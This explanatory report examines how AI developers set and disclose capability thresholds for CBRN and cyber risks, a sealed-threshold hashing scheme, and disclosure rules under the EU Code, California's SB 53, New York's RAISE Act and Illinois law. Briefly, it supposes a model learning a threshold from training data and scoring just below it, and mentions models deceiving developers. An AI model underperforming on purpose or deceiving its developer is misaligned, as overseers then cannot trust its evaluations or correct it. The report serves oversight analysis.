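Google DeepMind's thresholds for CBRN weapons show how hard it is to tell an improved threshold from a relaxed one. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and the company couldn't rule out that it had also reached the critical level until further analysis convinced it that the model had not. The company then revised its framework, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the new version. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test had not changed significantly.

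Google DeepMind says the revised framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It now focuses more directly on the extra harm a model might cause, where before it focused mainly on capability. Some evidence supports this. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate but lacked the detail that attackers with modest resources would need, and outside testers of its chemical and biological abilities agreed. The company also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which novices worked with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

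But the public record would look much the same if the company had relaxed its threshold because models kept reaching it. If the company had published both versions, readers could see whether it had raised the threshold on the same quiz from, say, 60% to 75%, or had replaced the quiz with a better measure. The company kept its safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro, so the change may have made little practical difference to that model.

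The cyber result leaves a similar gap. After Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold, Google DeepMind judged it to be below the critical level because the model couldn't complete any of 13 new, more realistic challenges from start to finish. The company had sensibly commissioned these because it expected the older challenges to become too easy. But it didn't say how many of the 13 a model would have to solve to reach the critical level, so outsiders won't know what should follow if the next model solves two.

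Secrecy also makes it harder to compare companies. One developer might add safeguards at 40% and another at 70%, yet each could truthfully report that its models were below its threshold. Customers and regulators then can't favour the stricter company, so it has less reason to stay cautious.

### Disclosing part of the information

The simplest compromise is to publish the passing score and keep the questions private, as companies already do for some tests. According to Reed and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 gave thresholds for individual benchmarks. One benchmark was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan. Reed and colleagues also wanted Anthropic to explain how it would combine the results of several tests into a higher or lower rating.

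If the questions are secret, a company could also make its model look safer by switching to harder ones, which would lower the model's score. Outsiders would still see the same 60% threshold.

A company that keeps a threshold unpublished can still show the full material to someone independent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It asks developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, and whether they registered in advance the conditions that would change their conclusions. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer gives it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement in the system card. Without revealing the threshold, the statement might confirm that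 the company set it on 3 March, first ran the test on 20 March and did not change the threshold in between.

Reed and colleagues report that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with organisations such as national AI safety institutes. Companies may also brief governments informally on new capabilities or early red-teaming findings, as the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes, but the two sides decide between themselves what is useful to share. For Gemini 3 Pro, outside groups tested an earlier, similar version using their own methods, and Google DeepMind checked their findings against its own. However, outside groups can test a model without checking the company's threshold, and they may never learn what score would have changed the decision.

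Public confirmation seems to have been rarer, at least in early 2025. When a company withheld a detail because it was sensitive, Reed and colleagues counted the detail as disclosed if a third party vouched for it. Even so, none of the three cards met their criteria for describing elicitation or for stating what would have changed the conclusion. Three cards are a small sample, and the researchers have the impression that reporting has become more detailed.

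Anthropic's 2026 rules for outside review go further, because a reviewer sees the nearly complete risk report and can tell the public whether a redaction matters. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right. The policy doesn't require numerical thresholds, so there may be none for either kind of reviewer to check.

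### How a sealed threshold would work

A company that doesn't want to show anyone its threshold before the test could deposit a sealed copy and open it later. Cryptography makes this possible without a trusted person to hold the copy.

1. Before testing a model, the company writes a page that names the model, the test, the threshold and the response. Here, the test has 100 questions with one attempt at each, and the company will add safeguards if the model answers 60 or more correctly.
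2. It adds a long random string to the page. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed the wording could try every threshold from 0 to 100 until one matched.
3. It runs the page through a hash function such as SHA-256, a public procedure that turns any text into a fingerprint of 64 characters. The same page always produces the same fingerprint, and changing 60 to 61 produces a completely different one. Cryptographers know of no practical way to write another page with the same fingerprint.
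4. It sends the fingerprint to an outside body, which publishes it with the date. Nobody can work out the threshold from the fingerprint.
5. It tests the model, which answers 58 questions correctly.
6. It publishes the page and the random string. Anyone can run them through the same function and compare the result with the published fingerprint.

If the fingerprints match, the threshold was already 60 on the date of the deposit. If the company had written 55 and changed it to 60 after seeing the score of 58, the fingerprints would not match. The page could also include a fingerprint of the question file, so an auditor could later confirm that the company had not replaced the questions.

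The match shows that the page is at least as old as the deposit date, but not that the company deposited it before knowing how the model would score. Developers often test several versions of a model during training, so a company that had privately seen a score of 57 on a nearly finished version could deposit a threshold of 60 the next day. The company could provide stronger evidence by depositing the page before the final training run, or by letting an outside tester hold the questions until the deposit is public.

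The company could also deposit five pages, with thresholds of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and open only the one for 60. To prevent this, the outside body would have to keep a public register and accept only one page for each model and test. It would also have to set a date for opening every page, because otherwise a company whose model crossed the threshold could leave the page sealed.

Even a perfectly run deposit can't show that 60 was a sensible threshold, that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's ability, or that the company acted on the result. A government institute that received a readable page could object to a weak threshold before the test, but outsiders with only the fingerprint would learn the threshold too late to object. For most tests, publishing the threshold beforehand would be simpler and would let outsiders object in time. Sealing it makes more sense if the company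 worries that a model will learn the threshold from its training data and aim just below it, since the model couldn't work out the threshold from the fingerprint.

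## What must developers disclose by law, and to whom?

The Seoul commitments let companies decide which details of their thresholds to share privately with governments. Rules in the EU, California, New York and Illinois now govern some of these disclosures, but none requires a developer to publish the test score that triggers a response. The EU's voluntary code comes closest, calling for "measurable" risk tiers, though the regulator sees far more of them than the public does. The American state laws rely more on publication but mostly require developers to describe how they set thresholds.

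### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models came into force on 2 August 2025 (ALLAI, *GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Risk tiers come from the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply and show it some other way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its obligations.

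According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must define risk tiers for at least four dangers: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A tier therefore works much like a capability threshold. The company also describes the safeguards each tier calls for and estimates when a model will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far.

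Each signatory chooses how much risk is acceptable. It must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it can do so in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so it can comply without a numerical risk tolerance.

The Code's glossary doesn't define "measurable". The word could mean that a tier needs a named test and a score, or, less strictly, that a description is enough if experts could examine a model and agree on whether it fits the description.

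METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what the strict reading could look like. Its sample cyber tier describes a model that can carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The Code also requires a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. A developer using METR's tier could provide one by acting when a model reaches 50% reliability on four-hour challenges. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these sample tiers and that the draft doesn't always explain how to measure them.

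The Code's deadlines allow some changes to a tier after testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that predefined tiers prevent providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a deployment decision. A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. But it can revise the framework later if it records how and why in a changelog. A company that finished testing in May and planned to release the model in late June could loosen a tier before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, would learn of the change within five business days, but the public might not.

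#### What the AI Office and the public receive

The AI Office gets the complete framework and, by the time of release, a report on the model. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, how the company scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

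The company must also justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues compared described such conditions.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. If it believes a company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

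The public is entitled to much less. The Code requires companies to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, although AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes publication as a requirement without mentioning this condition. Companies may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A signatory could tell the AI Office that a tier begins at 60% on a particular test and publish only a one-sentence description of the tier.

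#### Enforcement so far

Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million.

No fine of this kind seems to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence of what the AI Office has done, because the office must keep the information it receives confidential and could have objected privately to a company's tiers. It may also have lacked the staff to examine the tiers closely. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

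### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least yearly. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

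This duty requires a developer to describe a process. The developer could arguably meet it by explaining that experts compare test results with written capability levels and that a committee decides, without naming the tests or giving the scores.

The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier draft would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire independent auditors from 2030. Legislators removed both requirements. The California State Assembly, in its analysis, called the bill "very light-touch" compared with SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. Legislators still called for "standardized, and objective reporting" in the law's opening findings, but this is hard to achieve if every developer describes its approach in its own terms.

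When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement. It can publish these in a system card. The law doesn't specifically require the developer to show which result would have led to a different decision.

#### Redactions and reports to the state

Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted material for five years.

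These rules protect readers less than they seem to, because a developer has to declare a redaction only if it removes something from a document. A developer that never puts the passing score in its framework has nothing to redact, so readers would see an ordinary paragraph about "significant uplift", with no black bar or note to indicate that the score was left out.

California's regulators don't automatically receive the numerical thresholds that developers leave out of their published frameworks. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. The law exempts both kinds of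 report from public records requests.

Under SB 53, crossing a capability threshold is not itself a critical safety incident. The term covers events such as deaths or injuries after the theft of a model's weights, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law therefore doesn't seem to have required OpenAI's public warning in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The model was still unreleased, so a confidential summary to the state might have been enough.

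#### How fines can reward vague promises

Only the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, and the fine can reach $1 million per violation. Suppose one company's framework rules out releasing a model that scores 60 or more on a biology test unless its safeguards stop 99 in 100 jailbreak attempts, while a second company promises "appropriate" safeguards for models that provide "significant" help. If both release a model that scores 65 with safeguards that stop 97 in 100 attempts, the first company has broken its framework, but a violation by the second would be harder to prove.

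The two companies took the same risk, but the first is more exposed to enforcement because it made the public a clearer promise. The attorney general could prove its violation from the company's own system card. To win against the second company, the state would have to persuade a court that 97 in 100 was not appropriate.

This incentive may not be very strong. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably matters more than the money. A company can also relax an inconvenient threshold, and it then has 30 days to publish the revised framework and a justification. It could release a model the day after the change and explain the change to the public almost a month later.

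The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban covers vague documents as well as precise ones, and statements outside the legal framework. A company that chose its thresholds after testing but claimed to have set them beforehand could be liable, even if it never published the numbers. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

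There seems to be no public record yet of a fine under SB 53 for breaking a framework. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026), alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its framework, and the state could bring such a case under laws other than SB 53. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

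### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, treats its framework requirement as the same as California's. But the text from the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds, which is one difference that could matter. A one-paragraph account of expert judgement might satisfy California's law but not New York's. Even so, New York's requirement is only for a description, with no mention of scores.

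New York may also be able to require more detail later. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office might use these powers to clarify how much detail a framework needs, although a developer could challenge a requirement to include numbers as going beyond the statute.

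New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act also omits the independent audits included in earlier drafts.

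Illinois kept audits in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers must publish frameworks and hire independent auditors from January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An engrossed version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) uses almost the same wording on thresholds as California, so Illinois also asks developers to describe a process. It adds an outside auditor who can check whether the company followed that process.

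Under the engrossed bill, the auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives a redacted copy, so the auditor may know more than the regulator.

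The auditor could help with one of the main problems in the public record by checking whether a company set its passing scores before testing, if its framework promised that it would. If the framework promised only that experts would consider the evidence as a whole, the auditor could confirm that they had met and done so. The bill does not require the auditor to judge whether the threshold was strict enough.

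The federal government may try to block these state laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that New York's and California's laws "could be prime targets".

### Powerful models below the compute line

The three state laws share a threshold of 10^26 operations, and some of the most capable models may fall below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

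Whether such a model is covered depends partly on which computing the company counts. California's law includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would be covered because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. If Kaplan's figures already include every stage, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models under the law.

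SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic, because a developer needs to have trained, or started training, only one model above the threshold. But the law's main duties apply only to models above the threshold, which the developer's framework must cover and whose release requires a transparency report. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but SB 53 would not require one for a model below the threshold. The whistleblower protections are broader, covering employees who report catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the threshold.

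The wording also leaves unclear whether the computing power used to train a large model counts toward a smaller model that learns from it. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it internal and uses its outputs to train a smaller model with 2 × 10^25. On a natural reading, the larger model's operations don't count toward the smaller one's total, so the company could release the smaller model without a transparency report. The larger model would still be subject to the framework and to the confidential summaries on internal use.

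Better algorithms will widen this gap. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations now will take 10^26 next year, which is no longer above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

The EU's lower threshold risks covering too many models. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities starting at 10^25 operations, so it would cover a model at 5 × 10^25 that the state laws miss. But the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU threshold within a few years.

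### Whether the law has made thresholds more exact

Published thresholds have not become noticeably more exact since these duties took effect. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to address SB 53 and the EU's Code, but the cyber tiers it calls "measurable", a word taken from the Code, are still descriptions. OpenAI evidently considers descriptions sufficient, but the AI Office hasn't publicly said whether they satisfy the Code. The Office may have received more detail in the fuller document behind the public summary.

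In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy still has no passing score for biology. Anthropic published some scores in its model cards before the law existed.

Promises in a voluntary policy may be harder to enforce if a company keeps that policy separate from its compliance document. If a court treats only the compliance document as the framework enforceable under SB 53, the company could break a stricter promise in its voluntary policy without risking a fine for noncompliance, provided that it had not misled anyone.

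xAI's revision is the clearest evidence that the law doesn't prevent thresholds from becoming vaguer. The company removed its limits on restricted answers and dishonesty in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. California requires a justification for a material change but not a replacement number. Meta moved the other way in April, when it introduced its 75% screen for cyber risk. Neither change shows what the law caused, since both companies had other reasons to rewrite their frameworks.

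The table shows who is entitled to see each part of a decision. For Illinois, it follows the engrossed bill.

| Regime | Threshold | Test result | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, for signatories | AI Office: the full tiers. Public: a summary, if necessary | AI Office: all relevant results, with samples. Public: a high-level description, if necessary | AI Office: a detailed justification and the conditions that would undermine it. Public: only what the summary contains |
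| California | Public: a description of the approach, with redactions. State: no fuller version automatically | Public: a summary at release. State: confidential summaries on internal use | Public: reasons for material changes to the framework, but no specific duty to justify a release |
| New York, from 2027 | Public: a description "in detail", with redactions | Public: a transparency report | Much as in California, unless new rules require more |
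| Illinois, framework and audits from 2028 | Public: as in California. Auditor: unredacted documents and other necessary records | Public and state: as in California. Auditor: the records needed to check compliance | Auditor: the records needed to check compliance. Public and state: a redacted audit report |
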